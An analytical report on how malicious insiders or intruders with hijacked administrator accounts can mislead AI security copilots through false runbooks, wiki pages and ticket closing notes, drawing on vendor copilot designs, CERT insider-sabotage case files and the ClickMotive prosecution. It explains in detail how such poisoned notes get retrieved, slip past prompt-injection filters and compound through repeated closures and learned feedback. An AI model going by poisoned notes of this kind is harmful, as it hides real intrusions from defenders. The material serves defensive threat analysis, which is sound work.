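# Insiders and Hijacked Administrator Accounts as Authors of Misleading Runbooks and Tickets

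## Who writes the notes that security copilots read

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and handles alerts from its monitoring software. Most alerts are false alarms, and recognising them takes local knowledge, such as which server sends out backups at night, which supplier logs in from abroad, and which odd-looking script an engineer runs every Friday. Staff record this knowledge in runbooks and tickets. A runbook is a set of instructions for handling a given kind of alert, fault or routine task. A ticket is the record of one alert, fault or request, including staff notes and their stated reason for closing it. Many teams also keep a wiki, a set of shared pages that colleagues edit directly. An "operational note" is any runbook entry, wiki page, ticket comment or closing reason that someone may later rely on.

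Security copilots increasingly read the operational notes that once only colleagues read. These AI assistants run on language models and help a SOC investigate and close alerts. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that the Triage Agent in Perception, its new suite of security agents, can triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, the company's security product. Copilots do this work better when they have the organisation's own notes, so vendors build them to use those notes. Anyone who can write a false note therefore has an opportunity to mislead the copilot, and the people best placed to do so are those the organisation has already authorised to write notes.

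### Who may write what

Write access mostly comes with the job. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. Students staff the first tier. They claim alerts from a queue, look up the addresses and domains involved, record what they found in the ticket, and decide whether to close it as a false alarm or escalate it. Second-tier analysts, who have access to more internal systems, take the harder cases, and managers review incident reports. The students' notes are used by the next tier and for later reference, so some of the most junior people in the SOC write a good part of its records.

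The same researchers built an assistant that loads a ticket, queries the SOC's tools and drafts a report. On eight real tickets, it cut the total handling time from about 105 minutes to about 68. The trial was small and the researchers were their own test users, but savings of that size explain why SOCs want these tools.

Companies divide the work more finely. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has published the design of the copilot in its own SOC. Detection engineers there write the rules that raise alerts and attach an investigation guide to each rule. Analysts must pick a closing reason for every case and can add a summary of why they closed it. System administrators, who run the servers and often work outside the SOC, commonly comment on tickets about their own machines and maintain the runbooks for them. An analyst who wants to know whether a server is behaving normally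 will usually ask its administrator, so analysts tend to accept a note from that administrator as the answer.

### The backup server

We use one example throughout. A backup server starts sending data to an address outside the company every night, and a detection rule raises an alert. A senior administrator writes in the ticket that the company has approved these transfers, and an analyst closes it as a false alarm. Some nights later the same rule fires again. This time a copilot handles the alert, finds the earlier ticket and recommends closing the new one for the same reason.

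If the note is true, it saves everyone time. If it is false, the transfers may be sending the company's data to a thief, and the copilot repeats the thief's explanation each time the alert fires. No one has changed the detection rule or disabled any logging, so the alert still fires correctly every night, but the SOC dismisses it.

### How the note reaches the copilot

The copilot finds the administrator's note through retrieval, which selects stored documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model as context. This usually takes four steps.

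1. The system stores the note and splits long documents into passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When an alert arrives, the system embeds the alert too and picks out the stored passages whose embeddings lie closest to it.
4. It places those passages in the model's context, next to the alert, and the model writes its answer from both.

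*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), a paper on attacks against such systems, represents them as a = G(q, R_k(q, K)), where q is the question, K the whole stored collection, R_k the retriever that returns the k most relevant passages, G the language model and a its answer. The organisation chooses and configures R_k and G, but its contributors write the documents in K, and this is where a false note acts. Someone who changes one document in K can change the answer while the model and the search software work as designed.

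Embeddings are only one way to choose the passages. Torq's *Recall Brings Implicit Learning to the SOC* rejects similarity search for past cases because two nearly identical strings can identify entirely different files. Torq's product, Recall, looks for closed cases that share an exact address, file fingerprint, hostname or email address with the new alert, then ranks them by how distinctive the match is and how recent the case is. Elastic's copilot simply fetches closed cases from the past 30 days that arose from the same detection rule. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes an agent for running cloud services that searches past incidents, facts saved by users and uploaded runbooks together, and can also query live wiki pages. The agent puts earlier sessions on the same machine or service first.

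Any of these methods could find the administrator's note, because it concerns the same rule, server and outside address as the new alert, and its wording is close to the question. The administrator only has to comment on the right ticket, while an outsider who plants a document in a large collection has to work to get it retrieved for the right question.

### What the copilot does with it

Elastic's design is the closest published match to the backup server example. It runs three language-model agents in turn. The first, Pattern Finder, looks for patterns in how analysts closed old cases. Elastic's engineers tell it in the prompt that the analyst's closing reason and summary "should be seen as the truth". The second agent takes the investigation guide as its primary instructions, runs its own queries and reaches a verdict. The third writes the summary that analysts see.

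With this added context, the copilot's accuracy rose from about 60% to 92%. Elastic counts a verdict as correct when it matches the closing reason the analyst chose. This works reasonably well for measuring the copilot's ordinary mistakes, but it cannot detect when a false note has misled both the copilot and the analyst. In the backup example, both would call the alert a false alarm, which would raise the accuracy score.

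Repetition makes this worse. Elastic's analysts can accept the copilot's verdict with one button, which fills in the closing notes and closes the case. The closed case then joins the history for the next alert. If an alert fires every night, a false note can continue to affect verdicts after the 30-day window has passed, because by the time the administrator's own ticket drops out, the window could contain a month of closures based on it.

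The system consults staff records and flags anyone who joined within the last 90 days, will leave within the next 90, or works in a higher-risk group such as the help desk. Because it finds the person through the email address in the alert, it checks the user whose activity set off the alert but not the person who wrote an old closing note.

Torq's Recall gives more weight to contradictions. If analysts closed half of the matching cases as false alarms and escalated the other half, it lowers its confidence and recommends further investigation. It also compares free-text notes with a case's formal label. In one of Torq's test scenarios, a past case is labeled "malicious", but a later note explains that the activity was part of an exercise by the company's own testers, and Recall follows the note rather than the label. This is plainly the better reading when the records are honest, but it also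 means that one sentence of free text can overturn the recorded verdict on a case. If the administrator's note is the only explanation on file, Recall has no conflicting account to compare it with.

### Copilots that learn from written feedback

In these designs the copilot picks up notes that analysts wrote for the record. Some products also let analysts write to the copilot directly. Microsoft documents such a feature in its Security Alert Triage Agent (formerly the Phishing Triage Agent), which classifies alerts as real threats or false alarms and resolves the false alarms by itself. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict changes the classification, writes the reason in ordinary language and ticks a box to teach the agent. The software turns the reason into a "lesson" and shows a preview. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence on similar alerts. In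 its training module *Manage Security Copilot agents*, Microsoft says that feedback to its agents persists and influences every later run until someone removes it.

The triage agent currently accepts such lessons only for email and collaboration alerts, so nobody could use this feature to teach it about the backup server. The design still matters because it puts one staff member's written statement directly into the copilot's memory.

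Microsoft has built in some controls. To teach the agent, a user needs at least the agent's own permissions, which include managing alerts and reading the content of reported emails. Before storing a lesson, the software checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and does not conflict with earlier feedback. A management page lists each lesson with the name of the person who gave it, and a Security Administrator can reject it. In the documented procedure, though, the analyst who writes a lesson also approves the preview and saves it. The conflict check compares the new lesson only with older lessons and does not test whether it is true, so the first lesson on a subject has little to conflict with.

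Microsoft's FAQ about these agents warns of poisoning by a "malicious or unintentionally mistaken update". As protection, an administrator decides who may give feedback and can later edit or delete what the agent has stored. Restricting who may give feedback keeps strangers out but does much less to stop an authorized person from lying. The FAQ's example of useful feedback is an analyst's remark that emails from a certain domain come from the company's training vendor and are not phishing unless the link leads to malware. That remark would look the same whether the analyst was right, careless or working for the phisher.

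### Two authors with permission to write

A malicious insider or an intruder using a hijacked account can write a false note under a trusted name. A malicious insider is an employee or contractor who deliberately misuses access granted for the job. A hijacked account is a legitimate user's account that an intruder operates, for example with a stolen password or login session. In the backup example, the thief may be the administrator or an intruder using the administrator's account.

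The ticketing system records the same name, role and permissions whether a note comes from an insider or from an intruder using a hijacked account. The two still differ in ways that matter for detection. The insider knows how colleagues phrase things and can answer follow-up questions in person. The intruder has to learn the house style from old tickets, and the account's real owner may see the note and disown it. But the intruder does not risk a career by writing it, as the insider does.

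Insiders and intruders with hijacked administrator accounts already have write access. An outsider without it must either break in first or get text in front of the copilot indirectly, such as through an email that a user reports or a public web page that the system collects. Controls on access and on unfamiliar sources can stop the outsider, but an intruder with a hijacked account has already got past them, and the insider never had to. Zhurekbay and colleagues include insider contributions to company knowledge bases among the ways a poisoned document can enter a collection, although the attacker they model needs only to insert one short document and has no standing with its readers.

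### False facts and hidden commands

Much of the work on securing language models concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command to the model inside text that the model is supposed to treat as data. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for the copilot to mark the message as safe. The administrator's note contains a false statement, that the company approved some transfers, rather than a command. A copilot that accepts the statement draws a reasonable conclusion from it. Zhurekbay and colleagues similarly distinguish poisoning of the stored collection from prompt injection.

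The distinction determines which defences apply. A filter for hidden commands looks for text meant to direct the model, and "the company approved these transfers" contains none. Elastic gives Pattern Finder no tools and argues that injected content cannot override its behaviour because it works only from the data passed to it. This is a sensible guard against commands, but a false closing reason can mislead the agent without overriding its behaviour. The agent is working as intended when it reports that analysts have always dismissed this alert.

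Runbooks consist of instructions, and Elastic's investigating agent is supposed to follow the guide it receives, so a filter that stripped out every instruction would make the guide useless. A dishonest author could openly tell readers to skip a check, and that instruction would look like any other step.

A false document may be contradicted by a true one that the copilot also reads. In *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a fictional employee planted a false sales report, but Microsoft's office assistant presented it alongside the genuine one, and the attack needed added commands to suppress the genuine report. The backup server case is harder for the defender because companies keep genuine sales reports but seldom file a document stating that they have *not* approved something. The logs show that the data left and where it went, but not whether anyone approved it, and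 the best evidence of approval is often the word of the person responsible for the server.

### No public case joins all the parts

As of December 2026, there is no known public case of a security copilot misleading a SOC by relying on a false operational note written by a trusted author. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because copilots with access to closed tickets are recent, companies publish few of their internal incidents, and a successful attack of this kind gets the alert closed as routine, leaving no investigation to report.

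The evidence therefore comes from three kinds of source. Insider case files and court records are evidence of what trusted staff do when they turn on an employer and how they hide it from colleagues. Incident reports can show what intruders do with an administrator's or analyst's account once they have it. Experiments test whether a false document changes a language model's answer and whether a defence stops it, but most use general-knowledge questions and attackers with no trusted role in the organisation. The links between these sources are inferences, and the weakest ones apply results from planted encyclopedia passages to an administrator's comments on a ticket.

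## What CERT's case files show about insider sabotage

CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), began studying insider computer crime with the US Secret Service in 2002. System administrators were the largest group of saboteurs in the case files, so the files are an obvious place to look for someone like the dishonest administrator in the backup server example. A few insiders falsified records, and at least one employer believed a false record and acted on it.

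### How the researchers built the files

The two organisations searched news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own files for cases in which current or former employees and contractors misused their access to an employer's systems. They kept incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002, in sectors the government classed as critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications and government. This left about 150 cases.

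For each case, researchers started from the damage and worked backwards to the moment when the insider first thought of causing it. They read investigators' reports, court records and news articles and, when they could, interviewed people who had dealt with the case. Then they answered several hundred set questions about the insider, the employer and the technical method. They calculated each percentage using only the cases in which they could answer the question.

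Three of the resulting reports are relevant here, and all have the main title *Insider Threat Study*. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) covered 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person, and left out crimes committed mainly for money or to steal information. Kowalski, Conway and colleagues (2008) covered 36 incidents in government, most of them fraud. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008) covered 52 incidents of sabotage, theft and fraud at information technology (IT) and telecommunications companies. The samples overlap because a sabotage case at a government agency could go into two reports.

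### Most saboteurs no longer had permission

The insiders in the 2005 sabotage study were mostly angry about work. A specific event, most often a dismissal, set off 92% of the attacks, and 84% were at least partly revenge. Of the insiders, 86% held technical jobs and 38% were system administrators. Other people had noticed worrying behaviour, such as lateness, arguments or poor work, in 80% of them, and in 31% of cases somebody else knew something about the plan or the attack. About 62% of the insiders had planned the harm in advance.

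Only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Employers had already disabled the access of another 31%, and had neglected to disable it for the remaining 26%. Many therefore got in with a colleague's password, a shared account or a secret account they had set up. A former employee who logs in as somebody else has more in common with an intruder using a hijacked account than with a current administrator who comments on a ticket under his own name.

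Even fewer were serving administrators. Employers had given 57% of the saboteurs administrator access at hiring, but 85% of that group no longer legitimately held it at the time of the attack. That leaves about four people who still did, plus perhaps one more whose access had grown since hiring. This study alone therefore provides very few cases for general claims about how trusted administrators behave when they turn on an employer.

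The two later reports include more people who still had permission:

| | Keeney and colleagues, sabotage | Kowalski and colleagues, IT and telecoms | Kowalski and colleagues, government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 49 | 52 | 36 |
| Current employees or contractors | 41% | 53% | 90% |
| Authorised access at the time | 43% | 50% | 85% |
| Used their own account | 30% | 56% | 58% (own account only) |
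| Revenge among the motives | 84% | 56% | 24% |
| Worrying behaviour beforehand | 80% | 55% | 43% |
| Colleagues saw them as disgruntled | 57% | 32% | about 21% |

The groups with more legitimate access gave fewer warnings. Much of this difference is probably due to the type of crime. Someone who sells driving licences from a government office wants to keep the job and has no reason to quarrel with the boss. Among the government insiders, 84% had no recorded breach of their employer's policies. The table cannot separate the effects of access and motive. But an administrator who is stealing data through a backup server also wants to keep his job, so his behaviour is likely to be closer to that of the government fraudsters than to that of the saboteurs.

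Not all the saboteurs acted out of anger. Keeney and colleagues describe a well-respected employee, proud of his reputation, who was missing his own deadlines. To hide this, he stopped programs, wiped disks and cut cables so that the project's test servers kept failing. Kowalski and colleagues, apparently describing the same case in the IT study, report that the trouble stopped when the company restricted each team member's access and resumed as soon as it relaxed the restrictions.

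### The administrator who framed his supervisor

Kowalski and colleagues open the government report with the case closest to the backup server example, which comes from a government agency. A network administrator arrived at work to find the network in trouble. He diagnosed the fault and had everything running again within half an hour. While he worked, he secretly downloaded a logic bomb, malicious code that waits for a set time or event before it runs. He then altered the network log to make it look as though his supervisor had sabotaged the network, and produced the log as evidence. The agency put the supervisor on leave, though the supervisor insisted throughout that he was innocent.

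The logic bomb never went off. In a shorter account of the case, Keeney and colleagues write that the administrator used it and a fake log entry to blame the supervisor for the network crash.

The agency began to suspect the administrator only after he behaved oddly at work and it traced items stolen from the office to him. An outside forensic specialist then found that the download had happened while the supervisor was away from the office, and that the administrator had modified the logs.

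Most of the administrator's story was true. The network had failed, he had repaired it, and there was a logic bomb on the system. He only had to lie about who had put it there. Others would naturally ask him what had happened because he had just fixed the fault, and he could edit the evidence they would use to check his story. The administrator of the backup server is in a similar position, since only his claim of approval is false.

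The supervisor, however, had every reason to dispute the log. When an analyst closes an alert as a false alarm, nobody is accused or has a job to defend, so a false note about approved transfers could go unchallenged for much longer. The administrator also drew suspicion through thefts and odd behaviour, which is worrying because a more careful administrator might have kept his job and been believed.

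Another administrator gained similar trust by helping to repair damage he had caused. In the IT report, Kowalski and colleagues describe a man who built his company's email server and then left for a better-paid job. The company let him keep an email account, which he used to crash the server. The company then asked him to help restore it, and while doing so he installed a modem that he later used to read executives' messages and pass information to competitors. The company eventually went out of business and put its losses from his actions at more than $7 million. An employee at a large telecommunications company took down a system that supplied addresses for emergency calls because he hoped to impress a new supervisor by fixing the outage.

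### Tampering with logs and production code

Kowalski and colleagues also interviewed an administrator for the government study who had framed his supervisor by a different method. He hid a logic bomb in a system utility and edited the supervisor's login settings to make the supervisor look responsible. His employer had configured its computers so that any user could run any administrator's command. By his own account, he could edit every log file, and he removed all traces of himself except those he had altered to point to the supervisor. But he forgot one log, which an outside forensic expert took months to find.

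He may be the contractor described in *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008), a CERT paper about insiders who used programming techniques. That contractor, a system administrator, put one logic bomb in the script that rotates, or archives, log files. Once the logs reached a certain size, the script would run his code and delete the organisation's files. He put a second logic bomb in his supervisor's login script. It would show the supervisor an insulting message, run the destructive code and then erase its own traces, including the log files.

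The same paper describes another insider, a programmer who used his boss's computer and username to add two lines of code to his employer's main product. Five months after he left the company, the code began inserting a stray letter "i" into customers' data transmissions. Kowalski and colleagues discuss this case in the IT report. The company had software that recorded every change to the product, but it did not require a second person to approve changes, and no one reviewed the record until the investigation.

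Sometimes a colleague found the tampering by accident. A system administrator who feared layoffs hid malicious code among the scripts on his employer's servers and timed it to run on his next birthday. The code could have wiped critical data on more than 70 servers. He kept his job but left the code in place. A programming error stopped it from running, and he allegedly corrected the error and reset the code for his following birthday. A few months before that date, another administrator found it while investigating a system error.

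A lottery fraud shows why investigators should check suspect records against data the insider has not altered. A manager in a state lottery's IT department removed the code that emailed the security department whenever someone changed ticket data. He then turned losing tickets he had bought into winners and collected about $63,000 over a year and a half. When shop managers grew suspicious of badly mangled winning tickets, lottery officials checked them with the lottery's own program, which showed them as winners. The officials discovered the fraud only by comparing the tickets with old data on backup tapes, which the manager had not altered. A copilot would make the same mistake if it checked a false comment in an IT ticket against later tickets based on that comment.

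### False statements in ordinary work

The government report also includes several insiders who misled colleagues with ordinary records or instructions, which are closer to ticket text than logs and code are. One IT manager, who suspected that his superiors had discovered his fraud, told a member of his staff to wipe the last four weeks of backup tapes, saying that the agency was moving to a new system and the old tapes would soon be useless. By the time management realised what he was doing, all but a few were blank. This is perhaps the closest parallel in these files to a false runbook step, because he gave a plausible technical instruction with a plausible reason, and giving such instructions was his job.

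A traffic court clerk removed people's fines from the court's database and entered a code meaning there had been an error, which is close to entering a false closing reason. The court did not require a supervisor to approve such corrections. In a larger scheme at another agency, an employee and two colleagues cut customers' bills in return for fees, at an estimated loss of more than $3 million. A quality check eventually found 32 large bill changes with no explanation attached. It might well have missed them if the conspirators had invented a reason for each one.

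A false entry can also mislead people well outside the office that holds it. One federal claims representative took revenge on the administrator of an online chat room by recording her as dead in a government database. She found out from a bank when she tried to open an account.

In another case, a college intern at a state agency inserted libellous material into one of its web pages as a joke. Only a small group of privileged users could publish files to the site, but the agency did not formally review what the pages said. The text stayed up until the end of the summer. Here too, the discovery depended on a complaint from the injured party, whose lawyer contacted the agency.

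One insider prepared an innocent explanation in advance by writing a letter about a plan to expose security problems and backdating it by a year. Most of the concealment in CERT's files is cruder. Insiders typically deleted records or used someone else's account.

### CERT's model of sabotage

CERT's researchers also studied how these cases developed over time. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) built a model from the 30 sabotage cases that had enough detail, out of the roughly 150 insider crimes in the original study. They used system dynamics, which represents a problem as quantities that raise or lower one another, often in loops. Their model has four main parts.

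1. *Unmet expectations.* An employee gets used to some freedom or status, such as sole control of the network. If managers are lax, he comes to expect more of it. Then a new supervisor, a missed promotion or a dismissal takes it away. All 30 insiders had an unmet expectation of some kind.
2. *Sanctions.* The disgruntled employee starts to behave badly and managers punish him. This may stop the behaviour, but it may also make him angrier, which leads to worse behaviour and more punishment. In 97% of the cases, supervisors or colleagues had noticed something worrying before the attack.
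3. *Hidden access paths.* The insider sets up ways into the system that management does not know about, such as secret accounts. These make his activity easier to hide, and success in hiding it encourages him to set up more. Three quarters of the insiders did this.
4. *Falling oversight.* Managers who trust their staff may monitor them less, and so find fewer warning signs. The risk then seems lower to them, whatever the real risk is, and they trust and monitor accordingly. Moore and colleagues call this the "Trust Trap".

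The Trust Trap seems to apply well to tickets. If a SOC closes an alert based only on an administrator's explanation and nothing bad appears to follow, it has one more reason to accept his next explanation. But it hasn't learned whether the first one was true, because closing the alert ended the inquiry that might have tested it. In a system like Elastic's, where closed cases feed later verdicts, this loop could run without any manager deciding to relax. This is an inference, because Moore and colleagues modelled how managers watch employees and did not study how people or software rely on documents.

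Moore and colleagues also point out that organisations can create hidden access by forgetting what they have granted. For example, a manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period and later resigns, and nobody else remembers that the developer has it. Runbooks can similarly preserve forgotten permissions when an exception for one server remains after everyone who knew the reason for it has left. Moore and colleagues treat a logic bomb as a kind of access path too, since it lets a dismissed employee act on the network after the company has closed all his accounts. A false note written before an employee leaves could do the same. Disabling the administrator's account on his last day would leave his comment about the backup server in the ticket history, where a copilot could still find it.

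The parts of the model about anger apply less well here. An administrator who steals for money may have no grievance, and an intruder on a hijacked account has no employment history with the company. Watching for bad behaviour at work would not catch the intruder, and it might even direct suspicion at the account's real owner, who could be behaving badly for unrelated reasons.

### Who is missing from the files

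CERT's researchers could study only insiders who had been caught and reported. They found their cases through the press, the courts and the Secret Service, and they warn that many organisations do not disclose such incidents.

This bias matters a great deal for false notes because most of the known cases came to light through an irregularity or a system failure. In the 2005 study, people detected 63% of the incidents through an irregularity in information or a system and 42% through a system failure, with some overlap. Most of these people were customers, supervisors or others outside the security staff. In the IT study, 86% of the incidents came to light only after a noticeable irregularity or after a system became unavailable. People notice a deleted database within hours, but a sentence saying that the company approved some transfers breaks nothing, and a later reader has no obvious reason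 to question it. The small number of such sentences in the files is therefore very weak evidence of how often insiders write them.

The figures on concealment have the same weakness. About 76% of the saboteurs tried to hide their identity, their actions or both, yet system logs helped to identify 70% of the culprits. Anyone who falsified records successfully would probably be missing from the study or have an innocent colleague listed in their place, so these figures don't show that falsifying records rarely works.

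CERT also had no comparison group of employees who had the same grievances and did nothing. Moore and colleagues found "personal predispositions" to sabotage in all 30 of their cases, but their examples include personality conflicts, poor hygiene and misuse of expenses, which are common. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom five will commit sabotage, and that 97% of saboteurs and 10% of everyone else show worrying behaviour. About 1,000 innocent people would then show it along with the five saboteurs, so a worrying employee would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being a saboteur. The 97% comes from CERT and the other numbers are made up, but any realistic ones would give a similar problem. The researchers also knew how each case ended when they looked for early signs, which makes signs easier to find.

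The incidents are old as well. The most recent one in the original study happened in 2002, before the ClickMotive and Ubiquiti prosecutions and long before security copilots. Dial-up modems and backup tapes appear throughout. By December 2008 CERT's database had grown to more than 200 cases, but Cappelli and colleagues found programming techniques in only 15 of them. Because the cases are old, the percentages are a poor guide to how common each method is now. Age matters less for the individual stories, since an employer can still believe the person who fixed the fault.

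### What CERT recommends for privileged users

CERT's advice on administrators starts from the fact that they can often alter the records used to check on them. In the government report, Kowalski and colleagues recommend sending system logs to a secure location and backing them up, which would have made the framing harder in both cases. They also recommend keeping a trusted copy of each system's files and regularly comparing the current version with it. The same comparison would work for a runbook and would show who removed a check and when, but not whether the removal was justified.

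Both 2008 sector reports recommend separation of duty, a rule that no one can complete a sensitive change alone. Cappelli and colleagues thought controls on changes might have exposed the tampering in all 15 of their programming cases before the malicious code went live. Some of the organisations already had change-tracking software, but it allowed releases without a second person's approval, or nobody checked the logs. Their paper also repeats general advice from CERT's guide to insider threats, which CERT has revised several times since: train staff, respond to suspicious behaviour, manage accounts strictly and take extra care with system administrators.

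Nobody had shown that these measures work against the insiders in the files. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their countermeasures rest on expert opinion, because the case data rarely covered whether a countermeasure worked. The advice is sensible, and the cases show gaps it would have closed, but this is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

In the IT report, Kowalski and colleagues warn that a second approval is worthless if the approver signs without checking what is going out. An approver can read and test a code change, but an analyst has no comparable way to test an operational note such as the administrator's comment about the backup server. The government report has a better suggestion, that the final approver trace critical data back to its original source. For the backup server, this means asking whoever supposedly approved the transfers, through a channel the administrator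 does not control. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that such checks duplicate work and cost money, so a SOC could afford them for only a small share of its notes, and a good one to start with would be an exception that lets data leave the company every night.

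## Court records of administrators and incident responders who deceived colleagues

A jury has to consider whether an insider might have made an honest mistake, a question CERT's researchers seldom faced because they picked cases in which the insider had clearly misused his access. In the prosecution of Michael Thomas, an administrator who deleted some of his employer's troubleshooting guidance, the courts also had to decide whether someone with permission to delete almost anything can commit a crime by deleting it.

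### What Thomas did at ClickMotive

Thomas was the IT operations manager of ClickMotive, a Texas company that made software and hosted web pages for the car trade. He ran the network and the backups, and he could read any data and change any setting. Thomas was upset when the company fired his friend in the IT department, partly out of loyalty and partly because a smaller department meant more work for him.

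Judge Costa (2017), in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, set out what he did next, between a Friday evening in December 2011 and the following Monday morning:

- He deleted 625 files of backup history, along with the automated commands for future backups.
- He destroyed the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that backed up one of the servers, and did not switch on its replacement.
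- He entered false contact details for colleagues in the paging system, so that automatic alerts about faults would not reach them.
- He deleted pages from the internal wiki that employees used for troubleshooting.
- He changed a setting in the service that checks remote logins, so that remote access would fail the next time somebody rebooted the system.
- He forwarded executives' emails to an outside account he had just created.
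- He removed employees from the email groups that customers wrote to for support, and customers' requests went unnoticed.

ClickMotive spent more than $130,000 in expenses and staff time on repairs. A jury convicted Thomas in June 2016. He could have received ten years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody, followed by three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $131,391.21 in restitution.

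Thomas deleted wiki pages and, as far as the court records show, falsified none. Colleagues who looked for a page could see that it was gone, but a copilot ranks whatever passages remain in the collection and usually has no sign that a better one used to be there. Deletion could also help a false note succeed. In the *ConfusedPilot* experiment, the attacker needed extra commands to suppress a genuine report, but an administrator with Thomas's permissions could have deleted it.

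The false contact details are the closest thing in the case to a false operational note. Each was a short entry in a record that the paging software used without checking, and the man who wrote it was responsible for the integrity of the company's data. ClickMotive's systems could still detect a fault and send an alert, as they do in the backup server example, but the alert would go to the wrong place. Costa noted that this kept colleagues from learning about the rest of the damage during the weekend.

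### The defence that deleting files was his job

Prosecutors charged Thomas under section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The section applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally causes damage "without authorization" to a protected computer, a term that covers practically any computer connected to the internet. The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of information, programs, data or computer systems.

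Thomas did not dispute on appeal that he had done these things. He argued that they were not a crime, in three steps:

1. The Act's definition of damage does not mention harm, so even a routine deletion counts as damage.
2. His job included deleting data, removing programs and taking systems offline, so his employer had authorised him to cause damage.
3. A person acts "without authorization" only if he has no right at all to do that kind of thing. Thomas had some right to damage the system, so the provision could not apply to him.

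Costa, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, accepted the first two steps for the sake of argument. The government had conceded that some ordinary IT work counts as damage. He rejected the third step because it would protect any employee whose job involved deleting some files, no matter what else they destroyed.

Thomas had based the third step of his argument on cases about *access* to computers. For access crimes, the Act uses one phrase for people who enter a computer "without authorization" and another for people who exceed the access they have. Courts generally reserve the first phrase for outsiders with no right to enter at all, to keep the two groups separate. The damage provision has no second phrase for insiders, so Costa saw no reason to limit "without authorization" to outsiders there. He gave it its ordinary meaning, "without permission".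 Thomas's own lawyers had asked the trial judge to give the jury much the same definition.

A single impairment counts as damage under the Act, so a court has to ask whether the person had permission for each act. Costa also cited a 1996 Senate report, which named both outside hackers and "malicious insiders" as targets of the provision. He concluded that the Act forbids intentional damage when the person had "no permission to engage in that particular act of damage".

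Employers rarely write down every act they permit. Where they have not, Costa suggested looking at the "expected norms of intended use", a test he took from an earlier Fifth Circuit case about access. Administrators delete old files to free up storage and take servers offline to repair them, which impairs the system briefly for its long-term benefit. But an employer would rarely, if ever, have reason to authorise damage that only harms its system.

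Thomas's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, had warned that the verdict was "dangerous for anyone working in the IT industry". The security company Sophos reported his fear that an employee in a dispute with his employer could face a felony charge over a routine deletion. Costa answered that the Act punishes only intentional damage. That excludes accidents and was plainly enough for Thomas's case, but Ekeland's concern is reasonable in closer cases. An administrator who deletes a file nearly always means to delete it, so the outcome may depend on whether he had permission, which a jury may have to infer from the circumstances.

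### The evidence that it was no mistake

ClickMotive employees and outside IT experts told the jury that no normal malfunction would explain the problems, and that Thomas's actions fit neither ordinary maintenance nor a novice's mistakes. Employees found it strange that the wiki pages were missing. They also testified that someone in Thomas's position would have known what the changed login setting would do at the next reboot.

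The timing was also suspicious. Thomas took a series of actions over a single weekend, mostly from home. He went to the office once, on Sunday evening, and got in with another employee's credentials. While there he changed the remote login setting and left his resignation letter, so the failure would come after he had gone. Costa asked why anyone with permission would arrange things this way.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lewisville, Texas Systems Administrator Convicted of Federal Violations* (2016), Thomas admitted to his friend that he had "tinkered" with the system, deleted backups and taken passwords. He said he might have broken the law and, when the friend asked which law, named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He told the FBI that he had deleted the wiki pages and had wanted to make his replacement's job harder. He never told the agents that he had been trying to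 maintain or improve the system. In August 2013, two days before prosecutors planned to charge him, he flew to Brazil and stayed away for nearly three years.

ClickMotive had no specific policy on changing the wiki or on deleting backups and virtual machines, and prosecutors did not offer its employee handbook in evidence. They relied instead on general rules against disrupting the business or destroying its assets. The company's chief technology officer testified that nobody had permission to delete or impair data valuable to the company. The appeal judges still found the evidence overwhelming, so the lack of a written rule about runbooks would not by itself protect someone who sabotaged them.

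It is much less clear that a jury would have convicted Thomas over the wiki pages alone. The Justice Department said the experts testified about his activities "taken as a whole". Administrators do delete old pages, and without the other damage or his admissions, he could have said these were out of date. Costa's list of acts that no reasonable employee could think permitted included the false contact details but not the wiki.

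Prosecutors would have even less evidence against an administrator who wrote one false comment on a ticket and then carried on with his job. There would be no weekend of damage, no resignation and perhaps no friend he had confessed to. An expert could testify that the company had never approved the transfers, but this would show only that the comment was wrong. The administrator could say that somebody had told him the transfers were approved, or that he had confused two servers.

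### Would the ruling reach one false sentence?

If prosecutors could prove the administrator knew his comment about the backup server was false, they would have little trouble proving the rest of his conduct, since typing a comment into a ticketing system sends information to a computer. Permission should not be much of an obstacle either. The administrator may comment on tickets, just as Thomas could delete files, but under Costa's reasoning the court would ask whether the company permitted this particular comment. An employer is very unlikely to permit its staff to describe a theft as an approved transfer.

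They would have more difficulty proving damage. Thomas lost even under the broad definition he wanted, so Costa assumed that definition without deciding how much the word covers. Costa noted that some courts require more. A federal court in Florida required "some diminution in the completeness or usability" of data, and one in New York asked whether the system still worked as it had when the owner got it.

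An altered runbook could probably meet the Florida test. If the administrator deletes a step that tells analysts to check where the data is going, the runbook is less complete, and anyone who follows it will miss that check. This is close to what Thomas did to the paging system. A new comment on a ticket is a harder case, because it leaves every earlier record intact. Prosecutors could argue that the ticket has lost its integrity because it now gives a false reason for the transfers. The defence could reply that the database holds exactly what an authorised user typed, and that nothing has stopped working.

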